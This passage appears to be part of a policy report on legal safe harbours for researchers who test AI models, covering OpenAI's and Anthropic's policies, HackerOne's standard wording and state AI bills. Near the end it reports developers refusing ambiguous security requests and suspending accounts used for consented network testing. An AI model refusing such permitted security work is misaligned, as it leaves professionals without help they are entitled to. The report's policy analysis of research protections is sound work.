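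Developers have partly adopted the proposal. After reading an early draft, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety, though the scope remained somewhat ambiguous. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for such protections, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. Anthropic's bounty rules of May 2026 still let the company alone decide whether someone had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues consider this the most important thing to change, because a promise protects researchers less if the company that made it decides when it applies.

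In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard safe harbour for good-faith AI testing, which gives companies ready-made wording to authorise researchers and promise them legal protection. HackerOne's legal chief told CyberScoop that it extends earlier protections for security research, including the Justice Department's policy, to AI. Because the wording is standard, researchers don't have to interpret a different promise for each company. The safe harbour protects them only if the company whose system they test has adopted it.

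Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examines ten state measures on advanced AI, four of which had become law in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut by August. The measures neither make researchers liable nor give them a safe harbour. Disclose.io, which promotes legal protection for security researchers, argues that duties to reduce the risk of cyberattacks will give developers another reason to refuse ambiguous security requests. It presents this as an inference, and developers were refusing such requests before the bills existed.

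Connecticut's law comes closest to helping, because it defines a cyberattack only as access without the owner's permission or beyond it. If a professional uses a model to test a client's network with the client's consent, the test doesn't meet that definition. But the law doesn't stop a developer from treating the test as misuse and suspending the account.
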